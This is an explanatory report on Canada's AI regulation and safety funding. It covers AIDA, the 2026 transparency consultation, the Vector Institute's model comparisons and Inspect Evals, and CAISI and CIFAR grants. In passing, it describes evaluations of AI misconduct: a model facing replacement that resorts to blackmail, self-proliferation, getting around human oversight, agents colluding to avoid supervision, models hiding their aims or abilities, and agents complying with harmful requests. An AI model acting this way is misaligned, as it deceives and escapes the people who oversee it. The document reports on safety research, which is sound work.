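The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and bias, monitor their safeguards and publish a plain description of each system. A company could have been fined up to C$25 million or 5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

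However, the bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so a company could not tell from the text whether the main duties would apply to it. In late 2023, the government proposed amendments that listed seven kinds of high-impact use, including hiring, health care and policing.

Hadfield's work raises a more basic doubt about this approach, which assumed that officials could write good technical rules and keep them up to date. AIDA would have let the minister order a company suspected of breaking the rules to hire an independent auditor at its own expense. As in a regulatory market, the company would have paid an outside expert, but the auditor would have come in only after a suspected violation and would not have written any rules.

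In July 2023, while Parliament was considering AIDA, Hadfield, the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar and the publisher Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large AI models. Developers would tell the government in confidence about a model's size, training and abilities. The proposal was mainly about the United States, but the Canadian government also could not oversee models it did not know about. AIDA as introduced contained no such registry.

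Other critics objected to how Ottawa had prepared the bill. The Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, held a meeting on AIDA with more than 30 participants in October 2023. Its *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* says the Act surprised people who worked on AI policy, because the government had not consulted the public before introducing it. Some critics also thought the federal industry department should not both promote AI and police it, and wanted the bill to protect workers' rights. Bengio thought speed mattered more, and in February 2024 he urged members of Parliament to pass a law quickly.

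AIDA lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and Parliament was prorogued, a suspension that ends every government bill that has not passed. A House of Commons committee was still working on Bill C-27, which contained AIDA, after two and a half years. Disputes over the bill contributed to the delay, but Parliament never voted it down.

The new government did not bring it back. Evan Solomon, who became AI minister in May 2025, said he would put less emphasis on regulation than his predecessors had. Pressure for more openness continued. In *ISED Consultation on Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Canadian Bar Association favours standards based on transparency and auditing over trade secrecy for many aspects of AI development, partly because such standards would make it harder to use AI systems in secret.

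### The 2026 consultation on transparency

On 23 July 2026, the Government of Canada (2026) asked the public how to make AI more transparent, seven weeks after it had released its new national strategy. The Government of Canada's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026) considers five possible areas for action:

- detecting AI-generated content
- telling people when they are dealing with an AI system
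- publishing clearer information about AI systems
- tracking serious incidents
- keeping track of what AI agents do.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's submission makes nine recommendations and draws on the work of 20 researchers in computer science, law, psychology, economics and philosophy. The institute says the submission's central argument is that transparency should be treated as "information infrastructure".

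Infrastructure usually means something that many people can use for different purposes, such as a road or a land registry. A shared record of AI failures could help a hospital choose a product and a regulator decide what to inspect, whereas a label on a chatbot informs only the person using it. If three hospitals each found that the same transcription program had recorded the wrong drug dose, each might treat it as an isolated mistake, but somebody reading a shared record could see the pattern.

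The government's discussion paper also recognises that labels have limits. People may stop noticing them, or assume that anything without one is real. Suppose 50 of 100 images are AI-generated and 40 of those are labelled. Ten of the 60 unlabelled images, or 17%, are still AI-generated, and scammers would try to get their fakes into that group.

There is no sign that the government has adopted any of the institute's nine recommendations. The consultation closed only in late September 2026, and the discussion paper left open whether Ottawa would do anything further. Two bills before Parliament cover part of the subject, but the government introduced both before the consultation began. According to Global News' *Is it AI or human?*, the privacy bill, C-36, would require organisations to be open about important automated decisions about people. The online safety bill, C-34, would make social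 media companies label synthetic content that people could mistake for a real recording.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (2026) that C-36 is unlikely to make automated decisions more transparent before at least 2030, and that C-34 does not fully deal with misleading content. He wants a separate transparency law that would require AI companies to publish their safety policies, including when they escalate a dangerous case, and to disclose which works they used in training. Companies would also have to report each year on government and police demands for users' data.

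The federal plan closest to Hadfield's idea is a Trusted AI Certification program, which the government is developing to help people and businesses identify responsible systems. The Standards Council of Canada already accredits private organisations that certify companies' compliance with AI standards. But certification is normally voluntary, whereas a regulatory market would require companies to hire a regulator. There is no public evidence that the program came from Hadfield's work.

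### Members who start from present harms

Many of the institute's researchers study how AI already affects people. At a 2026 conference on science and technology studies in Toronto, 22 members took part in nearly 30 sessions on subjects including labour, surveillance and data justice (who gains and who loses from data collection). The institute says they were asking who shapes technology and whom it serves.

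Karina Vold, a philosopher at the university, co-leads a partnership against racism in AI. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the partnership highlights how facial recognition and language models disproportionately harm Black and racialised communities, and calls for fairer governance of AI in Canada. There is good evidence for part of this claim. In 2019, the American standards agency NIST found that many facial recognition programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some racial groups than for others. With a tenfold difference, a program might wrongly match 10 of every 100,000 white people scanned with a list of suspects, and 100 of every 100,000 Black people.

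The institute's graduate fellows organised a workshop in 2026 that covered worker-led governance, in which employees help decide how their workplace uses AI. Workers are often the first to notice when a system fails, but their employer usually chooses the system. Better alignment would not necessarily help them, because a scheduling program that shortened warehouse workers' breaks exactly as their employer intended would be well aligned in the technical sense.

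A few companies own most of the computers, data and models, so they decide which problems AI addresses. Safety rules could strengthen their position if only the largest companies could afford to comply. People who share this concern might object to regulatory markets, because the companies choose and pay the regulator, while the people affected have no role unless the government gives them one. For example, a government could set a collision target for vans but overlook that their cameras record everyone on the street.

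The strongest reason to put these harms first is that people are suffering them now and researchers can measure them. But a harm that nobody can measure yet may still be severe, and extinction could not be reversed. Researchers can also study both. Vold, for instance, has co-written an academic chapter on how AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Duvenaud's work on gradual disempowerment is partly about who will hold power when companies and states no longer need workers.

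Trust is another subject that engineering alone cannot settle. A 2026 white paper led by Beth Coleman, a University of Toronto professor who studies technology and society, treats it as a problem for many disciplines. For example, a medical AI system might be very accurate, but patients whom a hospital had treated badly could still have good reasons not to trust how its staff would use the system.

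## What does the Vector Institute do for AI safety?

The Vector Institute employs engineers who test AI models, help build shared testing software and make tools for finding bias. They mostly assess whether a system is accurate, fair and reliable enough to use. Their work most relevant to catastrophic risk is on Inspect Evals, a free collection of tests that they helped start and that now covers hacking and deception.

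Much of the safety research published under Vector's name comes from affiliated professors such as Grosse, Duvenaud, McIlraith and Papernot. Professors also developed some of the best-known tests of AI models. Wenhu Chen developed MMLU-Pro, an exam in many academic subjects, and MMMU, which adds images to the questions. Victor Zhong developed OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer. CIFAR's *Building safer AI with advanced evaluation methods* (2025) presents both men's work as a contribution to safety, although a high exam score is evidence of knowledge, not safe behaviour. Vector's engineers run tests like these in the same way on many models and publish the results.

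### Eleven models, sixteen benchmarks

In April 2025, the Vector Institute released its first comparison of leading language models. Five engineers had begun the project in the summer of 2024, according to Hemmadi's *This new test shows the pros and cons of major AI models* (2025). The institute's *State of Evaluation Study* (2025) lists 11 models. Five were open, so anyone could download them: Llama 3.1 from Meta, Qwen2.5 from Alibaba, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large, and Command R+ from the Canadian company Cohere. The six closed models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic.

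In an article, the Vector Institute counts 16 benchmarks, or standard tests, in its *Evaluation Leaderboard*. The leaderboard has 16 rows, but four of them combine two versions of a test, so each model could receive 20 scores. Eleven rows cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and the other five cover agents that use tools over several steps. The article names OSWorld as one of the 16 benchmarks, but the leaderboard does not include it.

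Only three rows deal directly with dangerous behaviour or abilities. Two are capture-the-flag contests, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. One of these has 13 challenges from Google DeepMind, which worked with Vector to validate and release them. The third row, AgentHarm, tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests.

John Willes, who led the project, told Hemmadi that three evaluators could run the same benchmark and get three different results. One might give a model a single attempt at each question, while another might allow five attempts and count the best answer. Vector therefore published its code, the questions and the models' responses. According to the Vector Institute, a researcher can repeat a test by installing the software, choosing the models and benchmarks in a settings file and running one script. The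 leaderboard also links each score to a log of what the model did on every question.

A drawback of publishing everything is that developers can train new models on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Companies also retire old models, and then outsiders can't repeat the runs. The logs remain useful, but at least one link was wrong. In *Test*, posted by the user jwilles, apparently Willes himself, one version of the leaderboard's data file links DeepSeek-R1's score on easy science questions to a log from October 2024, nearly three months before the model came out. The score may still be correct, but a reader could not check it from that log.

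### What the engineers found

Closed models generally did better than open ones. The main exception was DeepSeek-R1, which scored 83.8% on MMLU-Pro, just behind o1 with 84.5% and ahead of Claude with 77.6%. Command R+ came last with 44.1%. Vector published this result even though Cohere, which makes Command R+, is one of its sponsors. The same article contains a favourable feature on Cohere's work in other languages.

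The models did worse on image questions when they had to write an answer instead of choosing one. Claude fell from 65% to 42% and o1 from 81% to 70%. Part of the drop comes from losing lucky guesses. The written part was also small. Its scores are consistent with 53 questions, of which o1 answered 37 correctly, Claude 22 and GPT-4o 19. The lead of o1 is convincing, but Claude's three extra correct answers over GPT-4o could easily be chance.

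The agent tests produced larger differences. GAIA consists of questions that are simple for people but require web searches and other tools, and SWE-bench Verified asks an agent to fix real faults in software. These are the scores in the same data file, rounded:

| Model | GAIA | DeepMind hacking challenges | SWE-bench Verified | AgentHarm, harmful tasks | AgentHarm, harmless tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
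| o1 | 41% | 46% | 0.4% | 9% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34% | 62% | 6.7% | 15% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 27% | 38% | 0.2% | 12% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 23% | 1.2% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% | 23% | 0.4% | 29% | 60% |

As with SafeArena's paired tasks, the harmless tasks help distinguish caution from incompetence. Claude and o3-mini have similar scores on harmful tasks, but o3-mini did much worse than Claude on the harmless ones, so part of its apparent safety is probably lack of skill. Dividing each model's harmful score by its harmless score gives 12% for o1, 18% for Claude, 23% for o3-mini, 49% for Gemini and 61% for GPT-4o. These ratios support Vector's conclusion that o1 and Claude were safer than GPT-4o and Gemini.

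The table also shows that a model can refuse harmful requests and still have dangerous skills. Claude refused often but was the best of the five at hacking, so anyone who found a way around its refusals would have had the most capable tool.

Vector's article says that the agent tests challenged all 11 models, but this version of the file has agent scores for only four of them. The fifth model in the table, o3-mini, is not on the article's list. Vector may have based its claim about all 11 models on runs it recorded elsewhere.

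### How quickly the scores aged

By July 2026, Steel.dev, which provides web browsers for AI agents, listed 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 on SWE-bench Verified and 92% for the best agent on GAIA. Vector's highest scores had been 6.7% and 41%.

Some of that gap comes from the software around the model, which determines what tools it has and how it uses them. Vector gave every model the same general-purpose agent program. In October 2024, Anthropic had already reported 49% on SWE-bench Verified for the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet using a program designed for coding, about seven times Vector's figure. A company choosing a product might prefer Anthropic's number, because the company would use the coding program too. Vector's approach is fairer for comparing models, but a weak agent program is misleading for estimating the worst a model could do, because a determined attacker would build a better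 one.

Other researchers have since run standardised comparisons. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covers nine agent benchmarks and reports that earlier testers had run only two of them with the same agent program on four or more of the models it studied. Vector's five comparable sets of scores are therefore more unusual than they look. But Deval Pandya, Vector's vice-president of AI engineering, told Hemmadi that there was no way to evaluate every new model continuously, and that he hoped other organisations would take on some of the work.

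### What Vector contributed to Inspect Evals

The study used Inspect, free testing software that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in May 2024. An Inspect test has three parts: a set of questions or tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a scoring rule. Because these parts are separate, a researcher can test another model by changing the model name in a single command.

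Inspect Evals is the library of ready-made tests for this software. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire explains that organisations had been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and meant that outsiders didn't check for mistakes. AISI, Vector and the British non-profit Arcadia Impact built the library and announced it in November 2024 with dozens of tests.

It is hard to say how much of Inspect Evals is Vector's work. Vector describes its own role as leading, while AISI credits Vector, Arcadia Impact and itself jointly. Arcadia's *Inspect Evals* describes Arcadia as the project's manager after the joint start, and *inspect-evals 0.30.0* lists Generality Labs as the current maintainer and Vector as a founding contributor. Volunteers do much of the later work, in groups that spend five weeks adding benchmarks. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source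 Repository* (2025) says the maintainers prefer tests that are hard for the best models and that involve doing a task instead of answering a question.

The library now goes well beyond the 2025 study. UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* includes these tests:

- 3,668 multiple-choice questions that indicate whether a model has hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity
- ten tasks from Google DeepMind on self-proliferation, such as installing a model on a new computer or operating a digital wallet
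- a fictional office in which a model that faces replacement may resort to blackmail
- tests of whether a model can reason about human oversight and get around it.

These tests are for catastrophic risk in the sense Bengio or Duvenaud would use, though Vector's engineers did not necessarily write any of them. They also vary in quality. The Decoder reports that a review of 445 papers on benchmarks found weaknesses in almost all the papers. For instance, a multiple-choice virology exam can show that a model knows the theory, but making a pathogen also requires laboratory skill.

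### How HumaniBench scores fairness and empathy

HumaniBench is Vector's test for models that read both images and text. It has roughly 32,000 questions about pictures of people. Some are multiple choice, some need a written answer, and some ask the model to draw a box around something in the picture.

The researchers start from principles such as fairness, ethics and empathy, and turn each into something they can count. For ethics, *HumaniBench* (2025) measures how often a model produces biased or harmful content when a question involves a social attribute such as age. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about pictures of young people and 1,000 about pictures of old people, and makes 20 biased remarks about the first group and 60 about the second. The model makes biased remarks about old people three times as often, even though its overall rate of 4% may look acceptable.

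Empathy is harder to measure. The model describes the same picture twice, once factually and once with empathy, and the scoring is based on signs of emotion and tone in the wording. A factual description of a photograph might be "A man sits on a step beside a flooded house." Adding "He looks exhausted after losing his home" might earn a higher score for empathy. But the man could be a volunteer taking a break, which would make the empathetic description less accurate. A model could also learn to use sympathetic words without responding any better to a person in distress.

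In the researchers' tests, commercial models generally did better than open ones on fairness and reasoning, but most models struggled to combine accuracy with ethical behaviour. According to *Human-MME* (2025), a later benchmark by another group, HumaniBench covers bodies and scenes with several people but does not test facial features or questions that involve more than one image. A company that wanted to use AI to compare a passport photograph with a traveller's face would therefore learn little from HumaniBench.

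Vector's engineers also make tools that change a system's output. The Vector Institute's *AI Engineering* describes UnBias-Plus as a free tool that detects and rewrites biased text. An employer could use such a tool to change "a young, energetic salesman" in a job advertisement to "an energetic salesperson". This is an easy case because the employer wants the new meaning. If a lawyer ran a witness statement through the same tool, it might remove the insult that the case was about. Automatic rewriting therefore needs a person who knows what the text is for, and detection alone is often safer.

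### Principles, companies and hospitals

Vector published six trust and safety principles in 2023. Under these principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, reflect democratic values, protect privacy and security, and stay safe throughout its use, and organisations should disclose problems responsibly and be accountable. Few companies would object to them. Vector later published a playbook for applying principles to product development, which is more useful to a team deciding whom to consult or what to test before a launch.

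There is no clear public evidence that the principles or the playbook led a company to delay, change or drop a product. Large firms already test models themselves. The Logic reports that smaller ones rely on outside benchmarks, so they have the most to gain from Vector's study, but the article does not name a firm that chose differently after reading the study. The best-documented change in practice involves Inspect, the British software. According to UK AISI, Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, abandoned its own testing framework after trying Inspect for three months. AISI deserves most of the credit for that, though a library of ready-made tests makes Inspect more attractive.

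In health care, Vector's engineers built CyclOps, an open toolkit that helps hospitals evaluate and monitor predictive models. It can detect when new patients' data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. For example, if a hospital replaces a laboratory machine and the new one gives readings 20% higher, a model that predicts serious infections might start warning about healthy patients. Staff can discover the problem by comparing recent readings with earlier ones, before they know which patients became ill. The comparison doesn't show whether the machine or the patients changed, so someone still has to investigate.

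A 2024 study associated the use of CHARTwatch, an early-warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, with 26% fewer unexpected deaths. Hospital staff built the system, not Vector's engineers, and the study compared periods before and after its introduction, so it cannot rule out other causes. Still, the result shows why people at Vector might regard slow adoption as a danger in itself.

### Does promoting adoption limit the safety work?

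Vector's stated aims are mainly economic, and when it announced the 2025 study it also advertised a place where industry partners can test models on their own business problems (Vector Institute, 2025). A critic could reasonably expect such an institute to concentrate on the risks that deter customers. A bank may not buy a system that discriminates against borrowers, because it could be sued. But the bank has little commercial reason to ask whether a much more powerful successor might escape human control, since the bank would bear only a tiny part of the loss and could not prevent such a loss of control alone.

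Vector's output fits this expectation fairly well. Of ten posts on its engineering page, eight are about evaluation or responsible AI and two are about building better systems. None of the titles is about loss of control or weapons. Titles are a crude measure, and the 2025 study did include hacking and harmful requests. But its advice was mostly for people choosing models or designing products.

The opposing view is that every kind of risk needs careful measurement. An engineer can test for deception with the same logs, software and statistical checks used in a fair test of customer service. Duvenaud, who worries far more about catastrophe than Vector's mission suggests, called independent public evaluations "a public good" when the study came out. Companies may also cooperate more readily with an institute they don't see as an opponent.

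This is right about the methods, but someone still has to decide which tests the engineers work on. The project has five people, so a month spent on another comparison of office assistants takes a month away from testing whether a model hides its abilities. Tests for catastrophic risk may also show that nobody should release the model yet, a conclusion no sponsor wants.

Government work could change which tests Vector runs, because public bodies can pay for tests that no company has reason to buy. By April 2025, Vector was working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and Pandya belonged to a group that advises federal officials on AI's risks. He told Hemmadi that governments were still working out how to turn knowledge of what models can do into rules.

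## How does Ottawa fund this research, and what does the money favour?

Ottawa funds AI safety research mainly through the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, grants from the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) and, since September 2026, a large commitment to LawZero. CAISI's grants go mostly to current or emerging problems. But if LawZero receives all the money it was promised, most federal funding specifically for safety will go to a single plan against catastrophic risk. Total safety funding is small compared with what Ottawa has promised for computing, companies and AI adoption.

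### The money in order

The 2017 federal budget provided C$125 million for the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. According to CIFAR (2024), this made Canada the first country with a national AI strategy. The money paid for the three national AI institutes and the first chairs, and its main purpose was to keep researchers in Canada.

The 2021 budget added C$443.8 million over ten years. The largest part, C$185 million, was for turning research into products, and C$162.2 million was for attracting and keeping academics. Neither budget had a separate amount for AI safety. But chair holders choose their own subjects, so Ottawa was paying for some safety research, such as Nicolas Papernot's work on privacy, before it had a safety budget.

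In 2024, the federal government promised C$50 million over five years for a safety institute, about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package. Computing received C$2 billion, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*.

The third strategy, "AI for All", followed on 4 June 2026. In Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Ottawa promises another C$50 million for CAISI and an increase in chairs from 130 to nearly 200. The document gives no overall total, and published totals differ:

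- Riehl (2026), in *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, reports C$2.3 billion.
- iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa's New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reaches C$2.86 billion.
- The law firm Gowling WLG gives C$2.7 billion.

Most of the difference between the first two totals probably comes from a C$500 million Business Development Bank of Canada programme that helps small companies finance AI tools. Without it, the new items priced in the strategy add up to C$2.36 billion. The C$2.7 billion may include items the strategy doesn't price, such as the chairs.

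The number of new chairs is also uncertain. The strategy starts from 130, which gives roughly 70 more, but CIFAR had counted 143 chair holders a month earlier, which would make the increase only about 57. At the average of C$570,000 per chair in CIFAR's 2026 round, the new chairs would cost between C$32 million and C$40 million. That range is consistent with BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, which puts the commitments to CAISI and the three institutes at over C$200 million, including C$180 million for items other than chairs.

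| Date | Commitment | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 2017 | First AI strategy | C$125 million | Original funding period over |
| 2021 | Second phase of the strategy | C$443.8 million over ten years | Under way |
| 2024 | CAISI | C$50 million over five years | Under way |
| June 2026 | Further money for CAISI | C$50 million | Announced |
| June 2026 | More CIFAR chairs | Not stated | Announced |
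| September 2026 | LawZero | C$150 million | Announced, repeated in the 2026 budget |
| December 2026 | CAISI research on cyber defence | C$2 million | Announced |

Ottawa can take years to award the money it announces. The 2024 computing funding included up to C$300 million to help companies pay for computing time, and Ottawa awarded the first C$66 million of it in May 2026. The new strategy then added C$700 million to the same fund, although the government had awarded less than a quarter of the original amount.

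### Did the 2026 budget confirm the strategy?

The federal budget of 5 November 2026 confirmed parts of the strategy, but the evidence that it confirmed the safety money is weak. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) reports that the budget builds on the strategy and repeats the commitment to LawZero. But the list of AI measures in BetaKit's *What's in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* (2026) includes neither the further C$50 million for CAISI nor the extra chairs.

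The list includes access to 500 megawatts of computing capacity for Canadian companies, C$100 million over three years to help municipalities use AI and issue permits online, and C$6.2 million over four years for Canada's part in the Global Partnership on AI. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada's technology* (2026) also mentions funding for digital regulation and AI governance. The Government of Canada's *Chapter 5* (2026), the budget's chapter on safety and sovereignty, opens with a list of new measures that covers defence, online safety and disaster preparedness but not AI safety.

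A budget doesn't have to repeat money the government has already approved, so none of this shows that Ottawa dropped its promise. But the C$50 million and the new chairs are best counted only as announced until a spending record confirms them.

On 3 December, AI minister Evan Solomon promised CAISI C$2 million for research on defending against cyberattacks. Days earlier, the government had disclosed an apparent attack on its own systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). It is unclear whether the C$2 million is new or part of the C$50 million promised in June.

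### How CAISI is built

CAISI has two arms. One is part of the federal industry department and works on projects the government chooses, many of them with the federal National Research Council. The other is the CAISI Research Program at CIFAR, where researchers propose the projects. The program received C$27 million of the original C$50 million.

This division lets each arm do work that would be awkward for the other. If officials asked whether a model could help someone attack a particular power station, they might have to keep the answer secret, whereas the CIFAR program generally publishes its work so that outsiders can check it.

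Papernot, from Toronto, and Catherine Régis, the Montreal law professor, direct the CIFAR program. A research council advises them. Its members come from CIFAR, the National Research Council, the three national institutes and the University of British Columbia. Most of these bodies employ or support people who might apply for grants.

Lowey (2025) points out in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that CAISI has no regulatory authority. It can pay for a test and advise a minister, but it cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. The June strategy gives it the job of carrying out "transparent evaluations of AI models", which will be difficult if a company refuses to cooperate and the model can't be downloaded.

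### From call to award

The first grants, called Catalyst Grants, went through these steps:

1. Papernot and Régis chose broad subjects, using the International AI Safety Report as a guide. They left out AI's environmental effects in order to concentrate the money on safety.
2. In early 2025, CIFAR invited proposals for basic or applied research.
3. Applicants uploaded their proposals to an online portal by 27 February.
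4. CIFAR announced ten winners on 4 June, 14 weeks after the deadline.
5. Each team received C$100,000 for one year.

That is fairly quick for public research money, which matters in a field where a model can be out of date within a year. Each grant supports up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). But if one costs C$90,000 a year, a C$100,000 grant can pay for only one and a few expenses, so a team that hires two needs money from elsewhere. A professor who spends four months hiring also has only eight months of the year left.

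Each of the ten teams includes a holder of a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, so the new money mostly reached people whom Ottawa was already funding. These professors already have laboratories and can start at once, but a philosopher or security researcher outside the three institutes would probably have gained more from the same C$100,000.

The small number of specialists also makes conflicts of interest hard to avoid. Sheila McIlraith, for example, sits on the research council and received one of the first grants. Funding bodies normally require members to leave the discussion of their own proposals, and barring members from applying would exclude some of the country's best-qualified researchers. CIFAR did not say in its announcement how it handled such cases, and publishing the rules would help.

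### What the program paid for

*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the program awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. Ten Catalyst Grants account for C$1 million. The other C$1.4 million went to two larger networks of researchers, which matches the maximum CIFAR had offered, C$700,000 each over two or three years.

Davidson calls the C$2.4 million "deployed", but the networks cannot have spent several years' money in the first few weeks. Even if the figure refers to awards rather than spending, it is less than half of the C$5.4 million CIFAR would give out each year if it spread C$27 million evenly over five years. Some of the C$27 million also pays for work outside the 12 projects. Davidson mentions Mila's AI Safety Studio and the Vector Institute's comparison of 11 models.

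In February 2026, CIFAR added four grants under the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute. Governments, companies and philanthropists contribute to the fund (Amii, 2026). Each Canadian project receives C$165,000 for one year, computing time and expert help, and may be extended for a second year. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, gives the total as C$1 million. The four grants come to C$660,000 for one year and C$1.32 million for two, so the total probably either includes a second year for only some projects or covers other costs.

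The table sorts all 16 projects by main subject. Projects on whether AI works reliably in a particular job have their own category because they fit none of the usual four.

| Kind of research | Projects | Money | Share of money |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alignment | 7 | C$960,000 | 31% |
| Machine learning security | 3 | C$300,000 | 10% |
| Responsible AI | 3 | C$1,500,000 | 49% |
| Reliability in particular jobs | 3 | C$300,000 | 10% |
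| Catastrophic risk as main subject | 0 | C$0 | 0% |
| Total | 16 | C$3,060,000 | 100% |

The seven alignment grants are the four from the Alignment Project and three Catalyst Grants, to Yoshua Bengio, Sheila McIlraith and Gillian Hadfield. McIlraith wants to turn written instructions, such as a training manual, into formal rules that an AI agent must follow and a person can read. Hadfield's project has AI agents debate one another to test and improve how well they reason about what a group of people with different values would accept.

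**Machine learning security.** Gauthier Gidel of Mila is adapting attacks on image classifiers to automatically find weaknesses in language models. Mijung Park of Amii is looking for ways to stop image generators from producing sexual content or reproducing private information from their training data. Ebrahim Bagheri, Jian Tang and Benjamin Fung work on knowledge graphs, databases of linked facts that search tools and chatbots use. If an attacker changed one link to make a drug appear safe during pregnancy, every chatbot that used the database could repeat the error.

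**Responsible AI.** Matthew Taylor and Brian McQuinn are building CIPHER, a tool that combines AI with human experts to detect foreign disinformation. The two networks deal with fake evidence in the legal system and with unequal treatment of people because of the language they use. For example, a filter might wrongly mark ordinary sentences in one dialect as abusive more often than the same statements in standard English.

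**Reliability.** Alán Aspuru-Guzik of Toronto is designing safeguards for AI-run chemistry laboratories. They include a recorder like an aircraft's black box, AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and a digital copy of the laboratory for monitoring conditions. Other teams are testing AI in robots and self-driving cars, and helping programmers keep control of code that AI writes for them.

The result depends heavily on the two networks. Without them, responsible AI would have one project and about 6% of the remaining money, and alignment would have 58%. The networks' money is also spread over a longer period. Together they receive about C$470,000 to C$700,000 a year, less than the seven alignment projects received for their first year.

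Some of the choices are debatable too. Park's project could count as responsible AI because privacy belongs to both fields. The table also leaves out a round of over C$1 million that CIFAR announced in March 2026 for "sociotechnical challenges". CIFAR uses that phrase for everything from bias to loss of human control, so the title doesn't show which category the money belongs in.

### Does the money favour present harms?

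In November 2024, CIFAR promised to address both short- and long-term risks. At a CIFAR webinar in February 2025, Papernot and Régis described a narrower starting point, saying the program would begin with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's survival. Lowey gives deepfakes, misinformation, privacy, security and discrimination as examples of near-term risks. By January 2026, Davidson's list of the program's concerns also included the loss of human control over increasingly autonomous systems.

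The awards partly match what the directors said. None of the 16 projects has catastrophic risk as its main subject. David Duvenaud and David Krueger, two of the professors who work on it most directly, do not lead any of them, though both hold federal chairs. CIFAR named only the winners, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers rejected proposals on catastrophic risk or received none.

However, the first round paid for part of Bengio's plan. He received C$100,000 to train language models, with the GFlowNets he helped invent, to find the hidden reasons behind what people say. Brooks describes the eventual aim as a guardrail that monitors AI agents. That aim is very close to Scientist AI, and CIFAR announced the grant one day after LawZero's launch. The grant was about 4% of the money the program awarded in 2025.

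The Alignment Project grants are also relevant to more powerful systems:

- Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto is using game theory to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents. Two agents that are each safe alone might still learn to help each other avoid supervision.
- Linglong Kong of Amii is studying whether further training can correct a model that cheats or hides its aims, or whether such behaviour needs stronger safeguards.
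- Yonatan Kahn, a physicist at the University of Toronto, trains models on simulated particle physics. He knows exactly which rules produced the data, so he can check whether a model learned those rules or only a shortcut. Nobody can make that check with text from the internet.
- Bei Jiang of Amii wants to measure failures too rare for ordinary tests to find.

Jiang's problem shows how one project can serve both concerns. Suppose a model gives complete instructions for a weapon in one conversation in ten million. A tester who tried a million conversations would have a 90% chance of seeing no failure at all. A standard statistical method is to divide a rare event into stages that are easier to observe. The model might start discussing the subject in 1% of conversations, give partial instructions in 1% of those, and give complete instructions in 0.1% of those. The overall rate is then

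0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0000001, or one in ten million.

The tester can estimate each stage with thousands of conversations instead of many millions, if new tests can start from the conversations that reached the previous stage. The estimate will be too low if the model sometimes skips a stage, for example by giving full instructions in response to an innocent question. The method would work just as well for a chatbot that very occasionally encouraged suicide.

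The grant program therefore leans towards present and emerging harms, but it does not exclude work on more dangerous systems. Including LawZero changes that balance. Canada's C$150 million for LawZero is 1,500 times Bengio's Catalyst Grant and more than five times CIFAR's whole safety budget. It makes up 60% of the C$252 million total, which also includes both CAISI commitments and the C$2 million for cyber defence.

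CAISI spreads small grants over many ideas, and few of the teams will be able to build anything large. The LawZero commitment puts a very large sum behind one idea, Scientist AI, which nobody has yet tested at scale. Researchers who take catastrophic risk seriously but doubt Scientist AI have few sources of mid-sized funding. A grant of C$2 million over four years, for example, would let a professor build a team without founding a new organisation.

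### Small sums and late plans

CIFAR's C$27 million was worth about US$19 million in February 2025. That month, according to Lowey, Amazon expected capital spending of around US$25 billion a quarter, mostly for AI. At that rate, Amazon would spend as much as CIFAR's safety program in less than two hours.

The comparison is a little unfair, because safety research needs fewer data centres than a cloud company. But academics still need enough computing power to study realistic models. Papernot said even Ottawa's C$2 billion for computing was "really just keeping us afloat". He suggested that cryptography could shift some of the cost of testing from regulators to companies, which would have to prove that a model had a certain property.

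Régis said the gap with industry had no easy solutions, but argued that it would widen further if governments stopped funding independent research. She is right that independence has a value beyond the size of the budget, because universities do not profit from a reassuring result. Papernot wants universities to test models for the same reason.

The 2026 strategy came later than planned, and Narcity's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*, a Canadian Press report, calls it "light on timelines and details". For example, the strategy does not state over how many years CAISI will receive its second C$50 million. The money would more than double the institute's original budget of C$10 million a year if spread over two years, but would increase it by only half if spread over ten.

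### Industry ahead of safety?

The C$50 million for CAISI is about 2% of the strategy's C$2.36 billion. That is the same share safety received in the 2024 package, even though agents and computer-driven attacks became much more capable between the two announcements.

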